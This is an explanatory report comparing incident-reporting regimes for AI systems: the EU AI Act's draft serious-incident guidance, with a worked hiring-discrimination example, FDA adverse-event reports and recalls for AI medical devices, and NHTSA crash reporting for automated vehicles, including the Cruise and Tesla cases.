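The Commission's draft uses a "but for" test of causation. An AI system caused the harm if, without the incident or malfunction, the harm would not have happened or probably would not have happened. The system is an indirect cause if it leads to harm through somebody else's decision. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system misreads a scan, a doctor relies on it and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient suffers. In another, a recruitment tool discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the remaining candidates.

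The link is weaker if recruiters read every CV and use the tool's ranking only as advice, since they might have rejected the same people anyway. The provider would then have to judge whether the ranking probably changed the result.

The draft excludes harm from wrong and unexpected use of the system, but includes harm from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. A recruiter who stops reading CVs and just accepts the ranking is misusing the tool, but the provider could have foreseen this, because the Act's article on human oversight warns about people relying too much on AI. The provider is the first to judge whether misuse was foreseeable, and it has an interest in calling its customer's error unexpected.

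A malfunction includes any failure to perform as well as the technical documentation specifies. If the documentation gives an error rate of 2% and the real rate rises to 3%, the tool has malfunctioned. Article 73 requires a report only if the errors led to one of the four harms, though Article 20 may still require the provider to tell the authority about the risk.

### Deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days

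The provider must report immediately once it has established that the system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely. It also has an outer limit, which runs from the day it becomes aware of the serious incident:

| Type of serious incident | Latest report after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |
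| Anything else | 15 days |

These are maximum periods, and the 15-day rule adds that the timing must reflect how severe the incident is.

After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link between its system and the death. For example, if software that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack near the bottom of the queue and the caller dies, the provider cannot wait for its engineers to work out whether a faster ambulance would have saved him.

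The wording of the 15-day rule is slightly circular. The period starts when the provider becomes aware of a serious incident, but an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm. A provider could therefore argue that it was not aware of one until it had finished investigating the cause. That reading would make the 15-day limit almost useless, because the provider already has to report immediately once a causal link is reasonably likely. It makes more sense to start the period when the provider knows of the harm and has a concrete reason to connect it with the system.

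Article 73 allows a provider to submit an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. The Commission applies the same idea to infrastructure, so if it is still unclear after two days whether the damage is permanent, the provider should report what it knows so far. Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report, whereas the Chinese cybersecurity rules require one within 30 days of closing an incident.

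Article 3(61) defines "widespread infringement" in two ways. The first covers breaches of EU law that harm the collective interests of people in at least two member states besides the one where the breach began or the company is based. The second covers the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three member states at once. It is unclear whether a breach must meet both definitions, but one is probably enough. The Commission says the breach must also be a serious incident.

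A collective interest is one that a group of people share. The Commission's examples are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions, but an ethnic group's interest in equal treatment seems to fit too. If so, a provider that sells a discriminatory hiring tool across Europe has two days, not 15, to report the discrimination. That would be the shortest deadline, although this kind of discrimination takes longer to establish than most injuries.

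### Investigating without destroying the evidence

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authorities, which the Commission takes to mean answering them within 24 hours.

The provider must inform the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. The Commission interprets this broadly to cover any change that could hamper the authorities' assessment, such as updating the software, overwriting training data, switching off monitoring tools or modifying logs.

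A provider can still correct a non-compliant system immediately, as Article 20 requires, because it only has to inform the authorities of the change and does not need their permission. A company could save a copy of the faulty model and its logs, email the authority and restore the previous version within an hour. Routine updates are a greater danger, because a company that installs new versions automatically could overwrite the faulty one before anyone realises that it is evidence. Such a company should archive every version it has used.

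### What the authority does with a report

The authority has seven days from receiving a report to take appropriate measures under Article 19 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. That article requires authorities to have a product withdrawn or recalled if it presents a serious risk that they cannot eliminate in any other way. Seven days is short if the first report is incomplete, so the authority may begin by asking questions.

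The market surveillance authority must also notify the European Commission of the incident immediately. If the report concerns fundamental rights, the authority must inform the national bodies that protect them, such as an equality body. Under the Digital Omnibus, these bodies now request further documents under the AI Act from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. They can still ask a company directly if other laws give them that power.

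Article 73 does not require the authority to warn other users of the same system. The Commission's draft has a heading for the Commission's role in informing other authorities, but only a few words about an "Alert System" under it. An employer in Portugal may therefore keep using a hiring tool for weeks after its provider has reported discrimination in Denmark, unless the provider warns its customers, as Article 20 may require.

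The Omnibus also redirects serious incident reports to the AI Office for systems that the Office supervises, with the same time limits. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Office now has exclusive supervision of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions, including AI in critical infrastructure and in regulated products.

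A company that builds a hiring tool on another company's model reports serious incidents to national authorities, while a model developer that sells its own hiring tool reports them to the AI Office. Employers who use the developer's tool normally remain under national supervision, so the AI Office and a national authority could learn of the same incident separately. The AI Office must pass its information to the authority in the provider's home country, which may not be the country where applicants lost interviews.

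### When the deployer has to report

Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. The authorities may therefore hear from the deployer well before they get the provider's report.

A deployer that cannot reach the provider takes over the provider's duties under Article 73, with any necessary adjustments. Under the draft, a provider counts as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours. An employer that writes to a small software firm on a Friday evening could therefore become responsible by Saturday evening for the full report and for investigating a model it cannot open. It could realistically save its own records, describe what happened and stop using the tool, and an authority should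 not expect much more.

Article 99(4) of the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, for breaking the duties it lists. Oddly, the list includes deployers' duties under Article 26 but not providers' duty to report under Article 73. A deployer that fails to pass on news of an incident therefore faces this fine, while the penalty for a provider that fails to report depends more on national law. The Omnibus changed this only for providers supervised by the AI Office, which can fine them for breaking any applicable provision of the Act.

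### Providers that already report under other laws

Some providers have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Article 73(9) sets this limit for Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, so that they don't have to report the same harm twice. Article 73(10) sets a similar limit for medical devices, because the rules for those devices cover injuries.

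The Commission names three laws whose reporting duties it considers equivalent to those in the AI Act. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive gives operators of essential services 24 hours to report a significant disruption. The NIS2 Directive, on cybersecurity, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms to report major IT incidents.

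These laws are mainly about whether a service keeps running. The Commission gives the example of an AI system that decides where to cut electricity during a shortage and keeps choosing poor districts because it uses a proxy for household income. The grid operator would report the power cuts under the other laws but might not report who lost power, so the AI Act keeps a separate duty to report that. A lending model that uses postcodes to turn down applicants from minority neighbourhoods can also discriminate without any IT failure.

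The draft applies the limit too widely, requiring reports only of fundamental rights incidents for all AI used in the infrastructure sectors listed in Annex III. Under Article 73(9), the limit depends on the provider's reporting duties under other laws, but the infrastructure laws mostly bind the operator. A software company that sells an AI system to a grid operator may have no duty to report under either directive. If the software permanently disabled a substation, the grid operator would tell the cybersecurity authority, but nobody would have to tell the authority that could order changes to the same software elsewhere.

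The draft also contradicts itself on this point. Under an earlier passage, an irreversible disruption reported under NIS2 also counts as a serious incident under the AI Act if an AI system caused it. That would make little sense if providers in these sectors had to report only breaches of rights. The final guidance should base the exemption on whether each provider has an equivalent duty, not on its sector.

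### The draft guidance after the consultation

The Act gave the European Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance, so even the draft was almost eight weeks late. The Commission took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025 and asked in particular about the overlap with other reporting rules. According to the Luxembourg Chamber of Commerce's *Publication of draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, the Commission also wanted practical examples of incidents and a list of points to clarify. The Commission does not appear to have published the responses, so it is hard to know what companies or campaigners objected to.

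The Commission's guidance on reporting serious incidents appears not to have been finalised as of early December 2026. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. In a later notice, reposted in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission promised to develop the guidance during 2026. Latvijas Banka, writing after the Omnibus became law, still lists the guidance as a draft.

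Parts of the draft are unfinished. The passage on when a provider should contact the body that certified its system breaks off after the word "if". The draft also lists machinery among the products covered by Article 73, but this has been wrong since the Omnibus moved machinery under its own rules. Latvijas Banka's summary mentions an explanation of when a provider becomes aware of an incident, but the draft contains no test for this, even though every maximum reporting period depends on it.

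### A screening tool that rejects one ethnic group

Suppose a company in Berlin sells an online tool that scores job applications. Employers in Germany, Austria and the Netherlands use it to automatically reject everyone below a certain score. About half of all applicants pass, whatever their names. On 10 January 2028 the company installs an update that lowers the scores of applicants with Turkish names, and only 35% of them now pass.

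In early March, a rejected applicant in Cologne resends his CV to the same employer under a German name and gets an interview. He complains on 6 March. The employer checks its records and finds that 14 of 40 applicants with Turkish names passed, compared with 180 of 360 others. If their true pass rate were still 50%, 14 or fewer would pass about 4% of the time, so the figures are suspicious but do not prove much. On 13 March the employer suspends the tool and writes to the provider, then to the German authority.

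The provider reads the message on 14 March. By 20 March it has run the old and new versions on CVs that differ only in the name and confirmed that the update is the cause. On 21 March it pools the results from all its customers. Out of 2,000 applicants with Turkish names, 700 passed instead of the expected 1,000, and the pattern is the same in all three countries.

The table shows the outer limit that would follow from each possible starting date.

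| Possible start in 2028 | What happens | 15-day limit | 2-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The update rejects its first applicants | 25 January | 12 January |
| 6 March | The employer receives a complaint | 21 March | 8 March |
| 13 March | The employer finds a pattern in its records | 28 March | 15 March |
| 14 March | The provider reads the employer's message | 29 March | 16 March |
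| 20 March | The provider confirms the cause | 4 April | 22 March |
| 21 March | The provider finds the pattern in three countries | 5 April | 23 March |

January is too early because nobody was aware of the harm then. The Act refers to the awareness of the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer", which probably means that the deployer's knowledge counts only when it has taken over the duty to report. The employer reached the provider within a day, so 6 and 13 March should not count either.

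The 15-day period most plausibly starts on 14 March, when the provider had figures for a whole group and a concrete reason to suspect its tool. The provider cannot use all 15 days, because it must report immediately when it confirms the cause on 20 March. On 21 March it finds the same pattern in three countries, which probably makes this a widespread infringement that must be reported by 23 March. But a strict authority could argue that the provider knew on 14 March that the same update was running in all three countries, so the report was due by 16 March. The safest course is to send an incomplete report to all three national authorities by 16 March, and to tell them before restoring the old version.

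The employer's position is less clear, because its 40 applicants may be too few for a serious incident if the Commission's "large scale" condition stands, and it cannot see the other 1,960 applicants. But the employer must suspend a tool that may present a risk, whatever the scale, so it was right to stop using the tool and tell both the provider and the authority.

The date on which the caller died because of a badly ranked emergency call is recorded, even if there may be a long argument about whether the software was to blame. Discrimination is harder to date, because each rejection looks ordinary until somebody compares it with others. The European Commission gives hiring as an example of a decision in which it may be difficult to assess whether AI has put someone at an unfair disadvantage. Even comparing rejections may not settle whether anyone broke the law. Under the EU's Racial Equality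 Directive, a rule that disadvantages an ethnic group without referring to ethnicity is lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. If the update had marked down weak German instead of Turkish names, the employer could argue that the job required good German, and a court might take years to decide.

A provider also has reasons to prefer a late date. The duty not to discriminate in hiring falls mainly on the employer, so by reporting, the provider would in effect tell the authorities that its customers may have broken the law. Article 73 also does not prevent rejected applicants who obtain the report from using it in court.

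The final guidance could remove much of the doubt by specifying that a provider is aware of a possible breach of rights once it has reasonable grounds to suspect a pattern, even if nobody has ruled on whether the pattern is legal. Until then, a provider could set its own threshold in its monitoring plan, such as a ten-point gap in pass rates across at least 500 applicants. The Berlin company's tool would have crossed that threshold within three weeks of the update, long before the man in Cologne sent his second CV.

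## Adverse-event reports on medical devices that use AI

Makers of medical devices had to report injuries and dangerous faults long before there were laws on AI. American manufacturers have had this duty since 1984, and a 1990 law extended it to hospitals, according to *Medical Devices; Medical Device Reporting* (2005) from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices in the United States. The FDA has authorised about 1,600 devices with AI, according to Mesko (2026) in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

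Most devices that use AI analyse medical images. They usually reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers had tested only three of the 1,357 devices for their effects on patients' health. Regulators therefore depend heavily on what they learn after a device is released.

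### What manufacturers and hospitals must report

The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* page sets out the American rules:

| Who reports | Event | Recipient | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Event that needs action to prevent substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 working days |
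| Hospital | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

Manufacturers have to report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again, even if it hurt no one this time. The AI Act does not require reports of such near misses. Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions, although their staff are usually the first to see them. The hospital rules do not cover doctors' private offices.

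In the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. Article 73 of the AI Act sets the same three periods. But the medical rules cover more events, because they count an incident as serious if it led to serious harm or "might have led" to it, according to the definitions reproduced in *Medical Devices* by HALMED, the Croatian regulator. As under the AI Act, harm from a doctor's decision based on the device's result also counts.

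The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to relax these rules. Manufacturers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report less critical serious incidents, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December 2026. MedTech Europe (2026), which lobbies for device makers, argues that much reporting is redundant because reports of serious incidents have risen by over 20% and corrective actions by only 1%. These figures are weak evidence for that, since one software update can resolve a hundred reports of the same fault, and companies may have corrected too little.

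### What 943 American reports contain

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of the FDA's reports on AI devices. It links 943 reports in MAUDE, the agency's public database of device problems, to 823 devices that the FDA cleared from 2010 to 2023.

A laboratory system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a home blood glucose monitor (275) together account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. Neither resembles the image-reading software that makes up most of the market. Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but this doesn't fit their table, in which the four largest product categories contain only 82%.

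A high number of reports does not show that a product is dangerous. Some of the glucose monitor's users had made mistakes, such as using expired test strips, and its manufacturer may be more diligent about reporting. Conversely, a remote heart-rate monitoring system had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people.

Many reports lack basic facts:

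| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The 73% may be too high, since the counts Babic and colleagues give for that field come to 65%. The missing locations matter more for AI than for a hip implant because software that works well in one hospital may work badly in another with different patients or equipment.

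The event categories are also unreliable. Manufacturers classed 91% of the events as malfunctions and only two as deaths, and both death reports indicated no link between the death and the device. In another case, heart-scan software gave a patient a negative result that doctors later found to be wrong. The manufacturer reported an injury, then traced the error to one of its human analysts. None of the three categories (malfunction, injury and death) distinguishes AI faults from hardware faults or human mistakes.

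A Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), found 1,401 reports on AI devices between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The most serious allegations concern TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports on TruDi in about three years before its maker added AI, and at least 100 in the four years afterwards, including reports of at least ten injuries. Two patients who had strokes are suing.

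The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence of a causal link. The reports are not enough to determine whether the company is right, because nobody has to include the number of operations. The roughly ninefold rise in reports per year could therefore partly reflect wider use.

### What recalls add

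A recall is stronger evidence of a defect than a report, because the manufacturer or the FDA has decided that the device needs correction or removal. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched all 950 AI devices on the FDA's list with its recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

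Devices without published clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for factors such as medical specialty and year of clearance. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push companies to launch too early, but these companies may also sell more units and have larger departments looking for defects.

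Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled by August 2024. They also searched MAUDE and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither source. The search used product and company names, so it may have missed some entries. Even so, the result suggests that companies often discover serious defects through channels that do not produce public reports.

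Among the recalled devices that did appear, the most common problem was that people had not used the device as its manufacturer expected. Of the 31 devices with such use problems, 12 were recalled. This does not prove that the reports gave early warning, because a safety notice often announces the correction itself.

### Why the forms miss AI failures

Suppose a hospital uses software that marks possible tumours on chest scans. The software misses one, but the radiologist sees it and the patient gets treatment. Nobody is injured, so the hospital has no duty to report. The manufacturer must report only if it hears about the miss and judges that a repeat would be likely to cause serious harm. If the software makes many such mistakes, the radiologists may stop looking at its marks. Babic and colleagues describe a similar case, in which doctors ignore an unhelpful tool and the regulator never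 learns that it is useless.

*From model failure to system harm* cites 266 reports on machine-learning devices, of which 16% described actual harm and only 4% described near misses (mistakes that somebody caught before they hurt a patient). Near misses are probably much more common than actual harm, so most of them must go unreported.

Some errors exist only across a group of cases. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the program may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly wrong. Babic and colleagues point out that no report about one patient can reveal this kind of error.

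A gradual decline is just as hard to report. Suppose the tumour software finds 92% of tumours when the hospital buys it and 86% two years later, because the hospital has replaced its scanners and now treats older patients. The software did not fail on any particular date. Each missed tumour looks like one of the 8% it would have missed anyway, and the patient may not learn of the tumour for another year.

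An overall detection rate can hide poor results in one group of patients. If the software finds 92% of tumours in nine-tenths of patients but only 72% in the rest, it finds 90% overall, which may be the figure in its manual. One hospital would seldom have enough cases from the smaller group to notice the difference. Testing before sale often misses such gaps too. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, fewer than a third of the clinical studies behind these devices gave separate data for men and women, and only a quarter looked at age groups.

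### Planned monitoring of performance

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA a report every three months if they have significantly updated the training data or the conditions of use have changed. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients get similar results and compare performance across demographic groups. These reports and checks would reveal some failures that injury reports miss, but manufacturers can't report changes they don't know about, which may include a hospital changing its scanners.

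For diagnostic tests, *Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (2017) already requires manufacturers to report any significant increase in expected erroneous results, compared with the device's stated performance. If the tumour software's stated performance were 92%, such a rule should catch a fall to 86%. But the software reads scans of the body rather than samples such as blood, so it comes under the general device regulation. The equivalent article in that regulation covers increases in non-serious incidents and side effects but does not mention erroneous results.

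Either approach requires finding out what was actually wrong with each patient. For the tumour software, that means comparing its marks with later biopsies and scans, including those of patients it had cleared. Hospitals hold these records, so manufacturers cannot do the work alone.

ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, is looking for hospitals to help it and the FDA develop a framework for tracking AI devices in use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Marcus Schabacker of ECRI urged hospitals to decide, when they buy a device, how they will detect failures and who can take it offline. The project is too new to have results.

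The FDA is considering its own rules. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on subjects including monitoring after release. It received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The agency also has fewer experts to handle more data. Reuters found that about 15 of 40 AI scientists in one key FDA unit had left after the government's cuts in early 2025. A new FDA reporting system, due to replace MAUDE in May 2026, may make reports easier to search, but it cannot fill in information that was never recorded.

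### Agreed change plans

Monitoring is of little use if a manufacturer hesitates to correct its software because each correction needs a new approval. The FDA addresses this with predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

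The company behind the tumour software could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. It might commit to releasing a new version only if, on scans the new version has never processed, it finds at least as many tumours as the old one, overall and in each age group. Such a plan avoids much of the argument over what counts as a significant change, a judgement the Chinese rules leave to the project leader. The EU reform would let manufacturers agree similar plans with the bodies that certify their devices, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists.

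No published study appears to have compared recalls or injuries between devices with and without such plans. Their main benefit should be faster correction, which matters for software that manufacturers change often. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received version updates. But a plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes. If a hospital replaces its scanners and nobody checks the results, the software can perform worse even if the manufacturer changes nothing.

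## Crash reports on automated cars in the United States

The US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), imposes the longest-running national duty to report incidents with autonomous systems. It served its Standing General Order on 108 companies in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). NHTSA has since amended the order three times. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. NHTSA consulted on this version in spring 2026 and decided to keep it unchanged.

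### Who must report, and which crashes count

The order binds only the companies NHTSA names, currently 106. They include carmakers, developers of driving software and operators of driverless fleets, but not private owners or drivers. If several companies are responsible for the same car, one report is normally enough, but each must make sure somebody has filed it. The Chinese scholars' draft has no such rule.

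The order covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and brake, but a human must pay attention throughout. A crash counts if the system was on at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't avoid a report because its software handed control back just before the impact. A robotaxi also counts as involved if it brakes suddenly and makes two other cars collide, even if nothing touches it.

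| Crash | Deadline under the 2023 version | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user hit | 1 day, with an update after 10 | 5 days |
| Air bag goes off | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle needs towing, automated driving system | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle needs towing, Level 2 system | 5 days | No report |
| Other damage, automated driving system | 15th of the next month | Same, but only for some crashes |
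| Other damage, Level 2 system | No report | No report |

The last change mainly ends the reporting of minor crashes that another driver caused. If a car runs into the back of a waiting robotaxi and does $800 of damage, the operator no longer has to report the crash. It must still report crashes that do more than $1,000 of damage, and those that do less if the robotaxi hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

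The deadline starts when the company receives "notice", which the order defines as information from any source, including news stories and lawsuits, whether or not the company has verified it. This starting point is much clearer than the EU AI Act's.

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* gives good reasons for dropping the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available at weekends, NHTSA often did not follow up for several days, and most companies contacted it directly after a notable crash anyway. The change to the towing rule is harder to defend, because a car that cannot drive away has often had a serious crash even if no air bag went off. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objected to this change and argued that the government should strengthen the programme instead.

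### What the reports contain

NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports a year, including updates. It estimates that 67 companies will report 5,425 crashes involving automated driving systems and 43 companies will report 3,704 involving Level 2 systems, though it considers the Level 2 figure a high estimate.

Tesla filed most of the Level 2 reports. By August 2025 it had reported more than 2,300 crashes, including 40 of the 43 fatal crashes in the data, according to The Verge. NHTSA warns that companies sometimes put crashes in the wrong category under earlier versions of the order, so the split between the two kinds of system is not fully reliable.

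The agency publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. The company is supposed to mark only the words that need protection. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla was redacting all its crash descriptions as of February 2026. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had been in at least 14 incidents by then. The public could learn the date and the damage, but not whether the robotaxi had turned into another car's path or a truck had reversed into it. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more deadly crashes and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted records.

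### Why raw counts mislead

The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, so the data give the number of crashes without the number of miles. Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they notice. In simplified form:

reports = miles driven × crashes per mile × share of crashes the company detects

The number of crash reports is the only information that is public for every company. One company might run robotaxis that its staff monitor remotely, while another might sell driver assistance to private owners and often learn of a crash only if the owner complains.

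| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 50 million | 10 million |
| Reportable crashes | 100 | 40 |
| Share detected | 100% | 25% |
| Reports filed | 100 | 10 |
| Reports per million miles | 2 | 1 |
| Crashes per million miles | 2 | 4 |

Company B's cars crash twice as often as company A's, but company A looks ten times as dangerous by number of reports and twice as dangerous by reports per mile. Dividing by miles is therefore not enough to correct the comparison, and it could make people more confident in the wrong answer.

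The same problem affects the count of 40 fatal Tesla crashes. Tesla has sold many cars with driver assistance, and they send it data after many crashes, whereas a carmaker whose cars are less connected may never learn that its driver assistance was on. But the Office of Senator Markey pointed out in a 2026 letter that Tesla receives no data from a crash violent enough to destroy the car's data link, so some of the worst crashes may be missing. Tesla may still learn of deaths from the police, the press or a lawsuit.

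Even if every crash were detected, it would be unfair to compare a robotaxi in city traffic with a driver-assistance system that people use mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile but happen at higher speeds.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

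Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time, but its first written reports left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had known about it before they met regulators on 3 October. The employees played a video of the crash and expected officials to see the dragging without an explanation, but a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the end. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

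In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay penalties of $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, which licenses robotaxi services, and $1.5 million to NHTSA, which also put it under closer supervision for at least two years. In November it admitted to the Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. These sums were small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December.

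The missing fact was the most useful one for preventing another injury. Another driver had caused the first impact, but the car pulled over because of a fault in Cruise's software, and the company recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to correct it. A regulator that only counted reports and checked their dates would have found nothing wrong. The omission was in the narrative, one of the three items that a company can ask to keep from the public. Legal protection for candid reports might have made Cruise's staff more forthcoming, but they also had a strong commercial reason to keep quiet, because the company depended on its permits.

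### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla because the company had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. Most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla had sent many of them in a single batch, and blamed a fault in its data collection that it said it had fixed.

The agency's questions suggest that the problem may have gone beyond one fault. In an October letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA asked about failed communication modules in cars, system outages, and data sources that had not identified crashes as intended. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which Tesla blamed on a drunk driver. A September version of the letter listed 123 possibly late reports and mentioned allegations that Tesla had not reported some crashes customers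 had told it about.

Whether Tesla broke the order depends largely on when it had notice. If a damaged car never sent its data, Tesla may not have known about the crash. If the data reached Tesla's servers but nobody looked at them for months, the better reading is that Tesla had notice when the data arrived, because the order counts "vehicle reports" and internal sources as notice. Otherwise a company could delay its deadlines by not searching its own records.

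The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. If all 123 reports were late and each counted as a separate violation, Tesla would reach that limit after 41 days of delay.

Tesla sent its first answers on 21 November 2025. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret "in perpetuity", partly because they reveal how the company finds and investigates incidents. Competitors might well learn from this information, but outsiders also need it to estimate how many crashes Tesla misses. TParts' *NHTSA Ends 15-Month Tesla Smart Summon Probe*, a blog post by a seller of car parts, listed the audit as open in April 2026. NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December.

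### What the reports led to

The clearest result of the order is an investigation into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), which is a Level 2 system despite its name. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), crash reports under the order prompted the investigation in October 2024. The agency suspected that FSD failed to detect when glare, fog or dust had impaired its cameras, and so did not warn the driver properly. The first stage covered about 2.4 million cars and closed in March 2026. The next stage, an engineering analysis, covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). In July, NHTSA demanded records connected with an internal Tesla document called "radar saves us", which might show what the company knew about the limits of relying on cameras.

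Nine crashes among millions of cars would be almost impossible to find without collecting reports centrally. But more than two years after the investigation began, there appears to have been no recall, so the five-day deadline has done little to get drivers a remedy sooner.

In September 2026, NHTSA also opened an investigation into comma.ai, whose openpilot software adds driver assistance to existing cars, over five crashes that killed three people. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that all five involved stopped vehicles. Comma.ai is on NHTSA's list of companies, but it is unclear whether its own reports prompted the investigation.

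Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has issued several recalls, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update:

| Date | Vehicles | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | More than 3,000 | Passed stopped school buses |
| June 2026 | Nearly 4,000 | Drove past ramp closures into motorway construction zones |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed motorway lanes |
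| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals |

The order covers crashes like the 2025 barrier collisions, but not most of the later problems. It does not require companies to report near misses, such as a robotaxi illegally passing a school bus without hitting a child. Cameras on school buses in Austin recorded many of these violations. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes several incidents behind the June recall. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, puts the number of recalled cars at almost 4,000.

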